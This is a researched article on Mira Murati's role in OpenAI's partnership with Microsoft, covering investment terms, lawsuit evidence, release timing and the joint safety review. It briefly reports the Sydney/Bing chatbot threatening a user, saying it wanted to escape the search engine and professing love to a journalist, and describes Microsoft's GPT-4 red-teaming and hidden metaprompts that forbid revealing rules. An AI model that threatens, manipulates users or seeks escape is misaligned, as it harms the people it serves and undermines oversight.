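# Mira Murati's role in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft

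## What was the partnership, and what was Murati's job in it?

Mira Murati is an engineer and executive who worked from 2018 to 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She ran its work on products and partnerships, became chief technology officer in 2022, and led the company for about two days in November 2023, after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. For most of her time there, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and sold its own products built on those models.

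Her two main counterparts at Microsoft were Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors, but in an unusual arrangement, the nonprofit's directors kept control. They could dismiss the chief executive, and most of them held no shares. Microsoft could therefore invest more than anyone else and still have no vote on who ran OpenAI.

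### The lawsuit behind the evidence

Much of what the public knows about the partnership comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it roughly $38 million to $44 million, sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and others had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Microsoft is also a defendant, accused of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers left that accusation to a jury. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she wrote that Musk had identified "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing, but she rejected a separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at his expense. The case went to trial in Oakland that spring.

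The court unsealed thousands of pages in January 2026. In his newsletter, the journalist Alex Heath reproduced passages from the filings and from partial depositions (testimony under oath before trial) of Altman, Nadella, Murati and several former directors (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, read more than 200 of the documents and described them as a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

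That selection affects some kinds of evidence more than others. An email from 2019 shows what its writer thought in 2019, regardless of who filed it, though an email supporting the other side may have been left out. A lawyer's summary of a contract is weaker evidence, because the lawyer chooses which clauses to include and how to describe them. OpenAI disputes Musk's version of its history, and Microsoft declined to comment to GeekWire on the January documents.

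The other main account is Charles Duhigg's December 2023 New Yorker article, *The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI*. Duhigg had access to both companies, but his article is probably slanted the opposite way, because the executives were describing their own joint success and were not under oath.

### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft was slow to make its first investment in OpenAI. OpenAI had run its research on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, since late 2016, but in early 2018 Scott complained in an internal email that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. By June 2019 he had changed his mind. He told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own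 AI instead. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was the most promising line of research available.

Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. It did not disclose the second round until it announced the third. OpenAI needed the computers as much as the money. Fortune (2023) reported at the time of the third round that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud to process its data and run its increasingly complex models. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a licence to its technology, and the licence expanded with each round. The terms below come largely from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes.

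| Year | Investment | What Microsoft could use | Microsoft staff allowed inside OpenAI | Ceiling on Microsoft's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $1 billion | One OpenAI model | – | 20 times the investment |
| 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Any model developed during the agreement | Up to 10 | 6 times |
| 2023 | $10 billion | All OpenAI intellectual property from before or during the agreement | Up to 20 | 6 times, rising 20% a year |

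The 2021 and 2023 licences did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for a future system about as capable as people across most work. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later models. The 2021 agreement also introduced revenue sharing between the companies, and the 2023 agreement set the split at 80–20.

These figures come from one side's lawyers, but testimony at the trial supports them. Musk's attorney showed Nadella a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from Brad Smith, the company's president. GeekWire reported that the memo projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion invested. Twenty times $1 billion, six times $2 billion and six times $10 billion add up to $92 billion, so Smith seems to have summed the three ceilings. Nadella confirmed the numbers and added that the return could just as easily have been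 zero.

The licence was probably the most important term for the release of models. It meant that a model trained at OpenAI could reach the public through either OpenAI's products or Microsoft's, and under the 2021 agreement Microsoft could release every new model short of AGI. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had to secure its access to what OpenAI invented. In an April 2022 email, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to end up as IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

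Microsoft also earned more as more people used the models. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, pointed out in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from the investment itself. Musk's lawyers write that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion and that the company then committed only half, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The quoted words appear to come from a Microsoft document, but the lawyers wrote the rest of the sentence, so the motive is less certain than the amount.

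An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 gave the limited partners (the outside investors) approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority, counted by money contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which effectively gave it a veto. But it had no seat on the nonprofit board, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that it had "zero voting rights" there. GeekWire's list of the memo's major decisions does not include releasing a model. The companies later set up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review releases.

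### Murati's posts

Accounts of Murati's career disagree about her title in 2022. GeekWire, describing notes she made that year, calls her "vice president of applied AI and partnerships". Other accounts say she was chief technology officer from that May. OpenAI's own announcements show that GeekWire's title was wrong for both halves of the year.

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Murati was becoming senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. It also announced that Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a new project. On 5 May 2022, Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, named Murati chief technology officer and said she had led the research, product and partnership functions for 18 months. The title in GeekWire's story is most likely an older one, from before the end of 2020.

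Murati joined OpenAI around the spring of 2018, judging by Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024), which put her time there at six and a half years when she resigned on 25 September 2024. The board made her interim chief executive on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, and replaced her two days later.

Her responsibilities changed over those years in ways that aren't clear from her titles. Partnerships were explicitly part of her job from December 2020. In May 2022, when she became chief technology officer, Altman also made Brad Lightcap chief operating officer and asked him to work with the applied AI teams on "our business and commercial strategies". By November 2023, OpenAI (2023) was describing her as head of research, product and safety, without mentioning partnerships. She was still one of the people Microsoft dealt with most, but Lightcap was by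 then responsible for at least part of the commercial side of the relationship. His role became clearer after she left, when BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that he was taking charge of corporate partnerships, including the one with Microsoft, and that OpenAI did not plan to hire another chief technology officer.

### What she is shown to have done

The court documents, as GeekWire reports them, do not show Murati negotiating contracts with Microsoft, and the only evidence that she did is that her job title included partnerships. Altman struck the first computing deal with Microsoft in 2016, before she arrived. He also wrote to Microsoft's team in February 2021, two months after partnerships became part of her title, to say that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". The people named on Microsoft's side are Nadella, Scott, Hood and Smith. Murati's absence may partly reflect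 how the documents were selected, since Musk's lawyers chose them to make a case about Altman.

The sources do show that Murati worked on turning models into products. In 2020 OpenAI credited her with strong leadership in launching its API, the company's first commercial product, which let outside programmers send text to a model and get text back. When she became senior vice president, she said OpenAI would use its models to improve products people already used and create new ones, "all of which allows us to gain experience with safe deployment". This was an early statement of what OpenAI came to call iterative deployment, the policy of releasing imperfect models in steps and learning from their use. The policy also suited Microsoft, which had many products that people already used.

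Murati also took part in arguments about the timing of releases. In a 2022 text exchange that Heath reproduces, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company was not doing enough to compete with Stability AI, a rival that gave its models away. Murati agreed that OpenAI should get its technology to as many people as possible, but she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks "at any cost" because a competitor was about to release a similar model. The exchange is about a rival, not Microsoft, so it shows little beyond her general attitude to haste. In her deposition, she described a $100 million revenue target for 2022 that Altman had tied to Microsoft's next investment.

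### Scott, Murati and GitHub Copilot

Duhigg's article is the best source on Murati's day-to-day work with Microsoft. Scott told him that Murati's composure was one of the reasons he agreed to the first investment. There is no reason to doubt that she impressed him, but the remark appeared more than four years after the investment, and in a June 2019 email Scott gave a different and weightier reason, the fear of falling behind Google. Her manner may have reassured him about a decision he already had strong reasons to make.

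Their best-documented joint project is GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. OpenAI's GPT language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and they had picked up some skill at writing computer code because the internet holds a great deal of it. Murati and Scott saw a possible product in this and looked for a part of Microsoft that would build it. They found GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, which Microsoft had bought in 2018. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, took the idea on. Others inside Microsoft objected, but the project went ahead.

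Copilot came out in June 2021 as a preview for a limited number of users. It ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code, and it suggested the next line or a whole function as the programmer typed. The model was often wrong, but this was less of a problem because the programmer could usually test a suggestion on the spot, then accept, change or ignore it. A year later, GitHub began charging individual users $10 a month. In July 2024, Nadella told investors that Copilot was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it.

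Musk's lawyers stress that Microsoft secured the wider licence in March 2021 and released its first product with OpenAI's technology "just three months later". The dates are right, but three months is a short time to find a division, win an internal argument and build a product, so the work must have been under way before the companies signed. The agreement may have removed obstacles to selling Copilot, but it is very unlikely to have started the project. According to Duhigg, Murati and Scott pushed for it together, without Microsoft demanding it of OpenAI.

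### The Azure OpenAI Service

Copilot put one specialised model into one Microsoft product, while the Azure OpenAI Service let Microsoft's business customers build on OpenAI's models. A company that already kept its data on Azure could call GPT-3 from there, under Microsoft's contracts and security controls, without becoming a customer of OpenAI. Microsoft announced the service in November 2021 and at first admitted customers by invitation. It opened the service more generally in January 2023, a week before announcing the $10 billion investment, though customers still had to apply and explain how they would use the models. Microsoft added GPT-4 that March.

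The Azure service made Microsoft a distributor of the same models that OpenAI was selling through its own API, and gave it a say in who could use them and for what. Murati's connection to the service is indirect, in that she had led the rollout of OpenAI's API and ran the teams that produced the models. GeekWire's long history of the partnership does not mention her setting up the Azure version or deciding its access rules, so any claim that she did would be a guess.

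### The terms in late 2026

Murati left before the companies rewrote the deal. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept a minority stake. The change needed Microsoft's consent under the 2019 approval rights. Afterward, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $135 billion, with no cap on its returns. OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing work. An independent panel now had to review any declaration of AGI.

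In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive. Microsoft (2026) announced the end of this exclusivity on 27 April. Under the amended agreement, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI may license them to others and sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, regardless of its technological progress. These payments are subject to a total cap, which The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

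The relationship is still large under the looser terms. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

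## Did Microsoft's money change what OpenAI released, and when?

On 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Murati wrote a list of complaints about how Altman ran OpenAI, and apparently gave it to him directly. The list became public at the trial, and Field quoted from it in The Verge article *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati wrote that the goal people at the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. By her account, Altman did not mind how OpenAI reached it, as long as it did. She also wrote that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals was causing "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything fast, because staff were repeatedly pressured to change priorities.

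Murati testified in her deposition that Altman had told her reaching the target mattered if OpenAI wanted Microsoft to keep investing.

This is fairly good evidence that Microsoft's money affected how people worked at OpenAI in 2022. The evidence that it led OpenAI to release any particular model sooner is much weaker, and competition with other AI companies explains several of the release dates at least as well.

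### Who said Microsoft wanted $100 million?

GeekWire, citing the transcript of Murati's deposition, reports that Altman told employees Nadella and Scott had said OpenAI needed to hit the target to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. Murati heard this from Altman, so her testimony is second-hand evidence of what Microsoft said. In the filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers leave out that the account came through Altman. They state as fact that Microsoft made the $100 million a condition of the money and was "prodding OpenAI to accelerate its own product development".

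Murati's part of this is credible. She wrote the target down more than a year before Musk sued, in a document meant for Altman, who would have known if she had misstated his position. The rest depends on whether Altman accurately reported what Nadella and Scott told him. He may have, but a demand from the largest investor was also a convenient argument for a chief executive who wanted his staff to sell more. Murati testified that on another occasion he misreported what OpenAI's legal department had decided about a safety review, according to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Confirmation from someone at Microsoft would help.

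Nadella and Scott both testified at the trial, but in the coverage by GeekWire and WIRED neither man confirms or denies the demand. The 2022 emails that Musk's side showed Nadella are about other worries. In one, quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella complained that Microsoft "will lose 4 bil next year!!!" on the partnership. He wanted a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how, because he saw no sense in spending so much without "control of destiny". Scott's testimony, as GeekWire reports it, was mainly about the 2019 investment. He said that, besides worrying about Google, Microsoft wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what Microsoft had to build.

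The court did not settle whether Microsoft pressed OpenAI for revenue either. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces the January 2026 ruling that sent the claim against Microsoft to a jury. In it, the judge listed evidence of what Microsoft knew about OpenAI's mission, donors and plans to restructure, but did not include the revenue target. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

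### What the target could have been for

The $100 million revenue target was 1% of Microsoft's $10 billion, so it can't have been a way for Microsoft to earn its money back. It wouldn't have made OpenAI self-supporting either, since it would have covered less than a fifth of the company's projected costs for 2022. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) cites company documents that put those costs at about $545 million, more than three-quarters of it for computing and data.

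It makes more sense as a test of demand. OpenAI had impressive models in 2022, but it had not shown that customers would pay much for them, and $100 million in sales would have given Nadella evidence to show his own board. Altman may also have used it to make a research organisation take selling seriously, though both explanations are guesses about motive.

OpenAI almost certainly missed the $100 million target. According to the documents Kahn cites, its 2022 revenue was just under $30 million, about 70% short unless the target was an annual rate or had a later deadline. Microsoft invested anyway in January 2023, so either the condition was never firm or ChatGPT's success made it irrelevant.

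The first seems somewhat more likely, because Microsoft's interest predated ChatGPT. It was already preparing the $10 billion investment in April 2022, GeekWire reports, and negotiations began that summer. Nadella suggested a dinner at Bill Gates's house, where Altman demonstrated GPT-4 on 24 August with Scott present. Seeing GPT-4 was a better reason to invest than GPT-3's sales figures. Heath found the account of the dinner among the exhibits, in a draft chapter of a book that Nadella was co-writing.

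The target soon looked small. By August 2023, OpenAI was reportedly earning $80 million a month (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*). At that rate, it would have earned $100 million in less than six weeks.

### Salespeople, ChatGPT and subscriptions

OpenAI responded to the target by expanding the team that takes products to market and building up its business with large companies. Both steps help sell existing models without requiring new ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the partnership had kept the company less commercial than it would otherwise have been. He said that hiring thousands of salespeople, which Microsoft already had, might have changed what OpenAI was.

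ChatGPT is the obvious release to suspect, because OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, two months after Murati's document and in the middle of the negotiations. Kahn says a cynic might connect the launch to OpenAI's fundraising, but OpenAI calls the timing a coincidence.

The history of the product mostly supports OpenAI's account. A team started building the chatbot in early 2022, but testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make specialised chatbots for professionals, lacked the right data, and returned to the general one almost as a last resort. Brockman said he had not been sure it would work. The chatbot was free to use and each exchange cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, so it was a poor way to reach a revenue target by the end of the year. It could still have helped impress an investor, but Altman and Murati both said its popularity surprised them.

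In mid-January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would turn on a paid subscription for ChatGPT. Altman replied that he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible. The only real reason to hurry, he wrote, was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity and delivering a bad user experience". He asked whether Nadella had "any preference on when we do it". According to Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft’s Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth*, Nadella replied that he would think about it, but that "getting this in place sooner is best".

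Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers ChatGPT had added. It had none yet, because legal issues had delayed charging for it. Altman told him ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, all that OpenAI could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The subscription, ChatGPT Plus, went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month.

Musk's lawyers used these messages to argue that Nadella pushed OpenAI to make money. Nadella did want the subscription soon, and it is telling that Altman asked an investor with no board seat when to launch it. But Altman had a date in mind, for a practical reason, before Nadella gave an opinion. Microsoft had already announced the $10 billion by the time Nadella asked about subscribers. The messages are about when to charge for a product that had been public for six weeks, so they are evidence of pressure on pricing, but they don't show that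 Microsoft rushed the release of a model.

### The case for releasing early

The other explanation is that Murati and Scott believed in early public release, and would have favoured it without any revenue target. "You cannot build AGI by just staying in the lab," Murati told Kahn in early 2023. She argued that a company can learn how people will use and misuse a model only by releasing it. OpenAI had not foreseen that writing software would be one of the most popular uses of GPT-3. It had feared political disinformation most, but the most common abuse was advertising spam. Murati also thought that society would cope better with very powerful AI if people had encountered weaker versions first.

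Scott held much the same view. He told an interviewer in 2023 that companies have to experiment in public. Microsoft would give imperfect software to large numbers of non-experts, starting with dull tasks such as word processing, and watch how they used it, while the users learned where it failed. In *Mira Murati, Chief Technology Officer, OpenAI* (2023), an episode of Behind the Tech, the podcast Scott hosts for Microsoft, he and Murati discussed how OpenAI could deploy its technology responsibly.

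Murati's examples support her point that OpenAI learned things from users that it had not predicted, but they don't show how many users it needed. A few thousand outside testers might have revealed the interest in code as well as a general release did. Critics quoted by Kahn compared the policy to handing out loaded guns to find out whether people would shoot each other. A former employee told him that talk of safety at OpenAI often seemed like "a fig leaf for business concerns".

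In December 2020, Murati had already argued publicly for releasing models step by step, so she did not invent the argument to excuse the target. But that was after Microsoft's first investment, and both she and Scott worked for companies that gained from the releases they were defending. The principle also gives little guidance on timing, since someone who believes in it could take the next step in March or in September.

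### Stability AI and other rivals

Murati's private messages are better evidence of her views than her interviews, because she was not writing for the public. In the 2022 exchange about Stability AI, she favoured wide release because she thought OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards among a fast-growing group of developers. She also thought that spreading the technology would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition in the long run. But she disliked letting a rival set the date, and wrote that a scramble to answer Stability was "not in line at all with my motivations".

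Altman was more willing to race. On 1 October 2022, the day after Murati's document, he sent OpenAI's board an email that Willison (2026) reproduces from the trial evidence. He wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

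The revenue target can't explain this plan, because a free model of that quality would have earned OpenAI nothing directly and might have drawn customers away from its paid models. Altman said he wanted to release one before competitors did.

Other releases fit the same pattern. The former employee who made the "fig leaf" complaint told Kahn that OpenAI had restricted access to its image generator, DALL-E 2, for fear of misuse, then quickly reversed the decision once Midjourney and Stability AI launched rival products. OpenAI says it widened access only after careful testing. Murati presented GPT-4o in May 2024, more than a year after Microsoft's $10 billion investment was settled. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI timed the demonstration to upstage Google, and its sources described "relentless pressure" to launch products.

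### Weighing the explanations

Money and principle usually favored the same decision, so most releases don't show which one motivated it. Murati's September document is useful because she believed in early release but objected to a commercial goal. She complained that "doing what the users want is not in the DNA of OpenAI", and that Altman would tell her things were moving too slowly while admitting that he didn't know what was going on. She wanted him to come to her for information and to propose changes through official channels. In the passages Field quotes, she did not object that OpenAI was releasing models too early.

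This fits her testimony. She stood by the criticisms but said they were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her. The document is therefore weak evidence that she thought Microsoft was making OpenAI reckless. It is still evidence of commercial pressure, which she described as one cause of the disorder she had to manage.

Microsoft's effect on what OpenAI released is easier to establish than its effect on when. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year, and OpenAI could not make the model open source during that year. Neither side disputed this in court. The money may also have narrowed OpenAI's research. Some former employees told Kahn that pressure to concentrate on language models grew after the first investment, partly because those models had immediate commercial uses. Altman and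 Sutskever said they chose language models as the most promising route to AGI, though Sutskever accepted that the partnership had created an expectation that OpenAI would make "some kind of a useful product". Nadella and Scott had picked OpenAI largely because of its work on language models, so Microsoft's money probably reinforced a choice OpenAI's researchers were already making.

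## Who checked the models before Microsoft released them?

Under its licence, Microsoft could release a model to the public before OpenAI did. It did so with GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for five weeks before OpenAI announced it. The Deployment Safety Board, the companies' joint review body, was supposed to check powerful models before their release.

People at OpenAI later described three failures around this review. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without the review board's approval. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the review board had approved three features of GPT-4 when it had approved only one. He also told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from review, but the company's general counsel contradicted him. Murati's actions are known only in the last case, when she sent the model to the review board anyway.

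### What the board was supposed to do

The fullest official description of the board's process comes from Microsoft (2023), in a statement on its AI safety policies for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. The companies set up the process in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or before someone built it into a further product. Staff from both companies then documented the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The board also examined the model's capabilities. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process on several models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft separately reviewed each finished product afterward.

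The thresholds matter because anyone who can decide that a model falls below them can skip the review. Microsoft's description of the board doesn't specify the thresholds, who decided whether a model met them, or whether the board could stop a release that one of the companies wanted. A Microsoft spokesman later said that a "predecessor" of the board had approved the GPT-4 version of Bing, and a body that approves releases can presumably refuse them. But there is no known case of a refusal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the company's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down (the NZ Herald reprinted the article).

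It is also unclear whether Murati sat on the board. Neither Microsoft's description of it nor the press accounts of the disputes name any members. Murati ran the teams that built the models, so she or her staff probably prepared OpenAI's share of the documents. She would then have been among the people whose work the board checked, though she could also have been a member.

### How Microsoft prepared GPT-4

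Microsoft's staff have described the company's own safety work in more detail. Its responsible AI division was among the first groups there to receive GPT-4. Red teams, experts who try to make a model misbehave, asked GPT-4 for bomb-making instructions and plans for robbing a bank. One tester told it to play a sexual predator talking to a child. It played the part so well that Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards.

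One safeguard was to train the model toward answers people preferred. Hundreds of workers compared pairs of its answers and picked the better one, and Microsoft trained the model on hundreds of thousands of these choices. OpenAI had pioneered this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Other safeguards controlled the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Microsoft attached hidden instructions, known as metaprompts, to every query, sometimes hundreds at a time. Some were simply to give polite and relevant answers, while others were to stop responding to certain requests or never to reveal the rules. Separate filters could block a harmful answer before the user saw it. Microsoft also had copies of GPT-4 talk to one another, over millions of exchanges, and try to provoke objectionable responses. When one succeeded, engineers adjusted the instructions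 and started again.

Finally, Microsoft released its products in stages. In the spring of 2023, only large companies could use the Office Copilots. By mid-November, tens of thousands of people had them. Microsoft sometimes used a small release to find out whether it needed a safeguard. When the image generator DALL-E 2 kept answering requests about covid-19 with pictures of empty shop shelves, some employees feared that the pictures would cause alarm, and others thought the worry was silly. Bird and Scott released it to a limited public, saw no alarm, and did not change it.

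That is a reasonable way to settle an argument about shop shelves, where a wrong guess does little harm. It also depends on someone at the company noticing users' complaints, and in India probably no one did.

### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. Gupta wrote that it had turned rude after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that they closely resembled what Bing told journalists three months later. Ben Schmidt, a data visualisation specialist who wrote about the complaint in February, said the Microsoft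 representative who answered Gupta had "no idea what's going on".

There is a dispute over which model Gupta was talking to and whether anyone had approved the test. Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test, and that the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely but did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, agreed that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". In 2024, both men belonged to a group of former employees publicly campaigning for stronger whistleblower protection.

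Microsoft's account seems to have changed. In February 2023 it said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing in India since late 2020. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not disclosed these tests at first. In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman that described the missing safety review. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

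If that is right, Shaw's denial was false. But Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, doesn't quote anyone at Microsoft confirming it. Still, the model Microsoft tested in India seems more likely than not to have been GPT-4. GPT-4 existed by August 2022, when Altman demonstrated it at Bill Gates's house, and the replies Gupta posted read very much like those of the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft later confirmed was running on GPT-4. Microsoft could also have tested several models in India under the same codename, in which case its statement about late 2020 would be true but wouldn't rule out GPT-4.

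Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. This is doubtful, because The New Yorker's account of the Indian episode mentions no such advice. Madhyamam may have confused it with OpenAI's reported warning about Bing's public launch.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. An employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a board meeting in December 2022 and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. He may not have known, since Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders at the time. But at least one employee knew by the day of the meeting, so it would be a little surprising if the chief executive did not.

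Microsoft was the company in a hurry. Nothing connects Murati to the decision, and it is not known whether she heard about the test before McCauley did. As chief technology officer, she very likely knew that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-4, but that does not mean she knew people in India were talking to it.

### Bing's launch and OpenAI's warning

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a preview for a limited number of users. Within days, its chatbot was giving some of them strange replies. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, and told him that it loved him and that he was unhappily married.

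Kevin Scott told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, because such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He and Murati usually argued for early release this way, but it is a poor defence of this launch, because Gupta had described much the same behaviour outside the lab, on Microsoft's own website, eleven weeks earlier.

Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search business, explained that very long chats could confuse the model and change its tone. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. The limit was crude but addressed the right cause. In its October statement, Microsoft listed the limit among Bing's safeguards but didn't mention that it had added it only after the launch went wrong.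 By mid-March almost anyone could use the new Bing, and Microsoft confirmed to Fortune (2023) that Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along.

Bing's behaviour in February is hard to reconcile with the months of preparation that Microsoft's staff described. Microsoft said it had put the product through many rounds of red teaming before the preview. Perhaps the testers kept their conversations short, or perhaps Microsoft released the first version before finishing the other safeguards.

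In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange replies, according to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. Microsoft went ahead. The Tribune, summarising the same report, adds that Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder". OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had therefore given Microsoft a reason to rush.

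This is the clearest known case of Microsoft wanting to release a model sooner than OpenAI did. OpenAI's caution turned out to be justified, though the company also had a commercial interest in delay because Bing competed with ChatGPT for users. Neither summary names who gave the warning. Murati's job and her contact with Scott would have made her a natural choice to deliver it, but there is no evidence that she did.

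The warning is also hard to reconcile with Shaw's statement that the predecessor board had reviewed and approved the GPT-4 version of Bing. If both are true, a joint body approved a launch that one of its two parent companies had advised delaying. OpenAI's representatives may have thought the risks were tolerable but the timing unwise, or they may have had little power to make Microsoft wait. Shaw probably used "predecessor" to mean the same review under an earlier name, because Microsoft says the processes began in 2021 and that GPT-4 went through them.

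### Three features of GPT-4

At the December 2022 meeting where McCauley learned about India, Altman told the directors that the joint review had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the paperwork. Only one had been approved, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

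The two features that lacked approval were the more contentious ones. One let customers fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further on their own examples for a particular task. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safety training, even if the customer doesn't intend it. The other feature used GPT-4 as a personal assistant.

Toner's finding is stronger evidence than a disputed conversation would be, because she checked what Altman had told the board against documents. It doesn't show why he was wrong, and his own explanation is not known. He could have misremembered, or assumed that approvals still in progress would come through. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination at the trial.

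No account describes Microsoft asking for the features or for a quick decision, though it had something to gain, because fine-tuning would have been useful to businesses that bought GPT-4 through Azure. The accounts do not mention Murati either, although her teams would have worked on both features.

One weakness in the arrangement was that OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company's safety, relied on Altman to tell them what the joint reviewers had decided. Toner caught the error only because she asked to see the documents.

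### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

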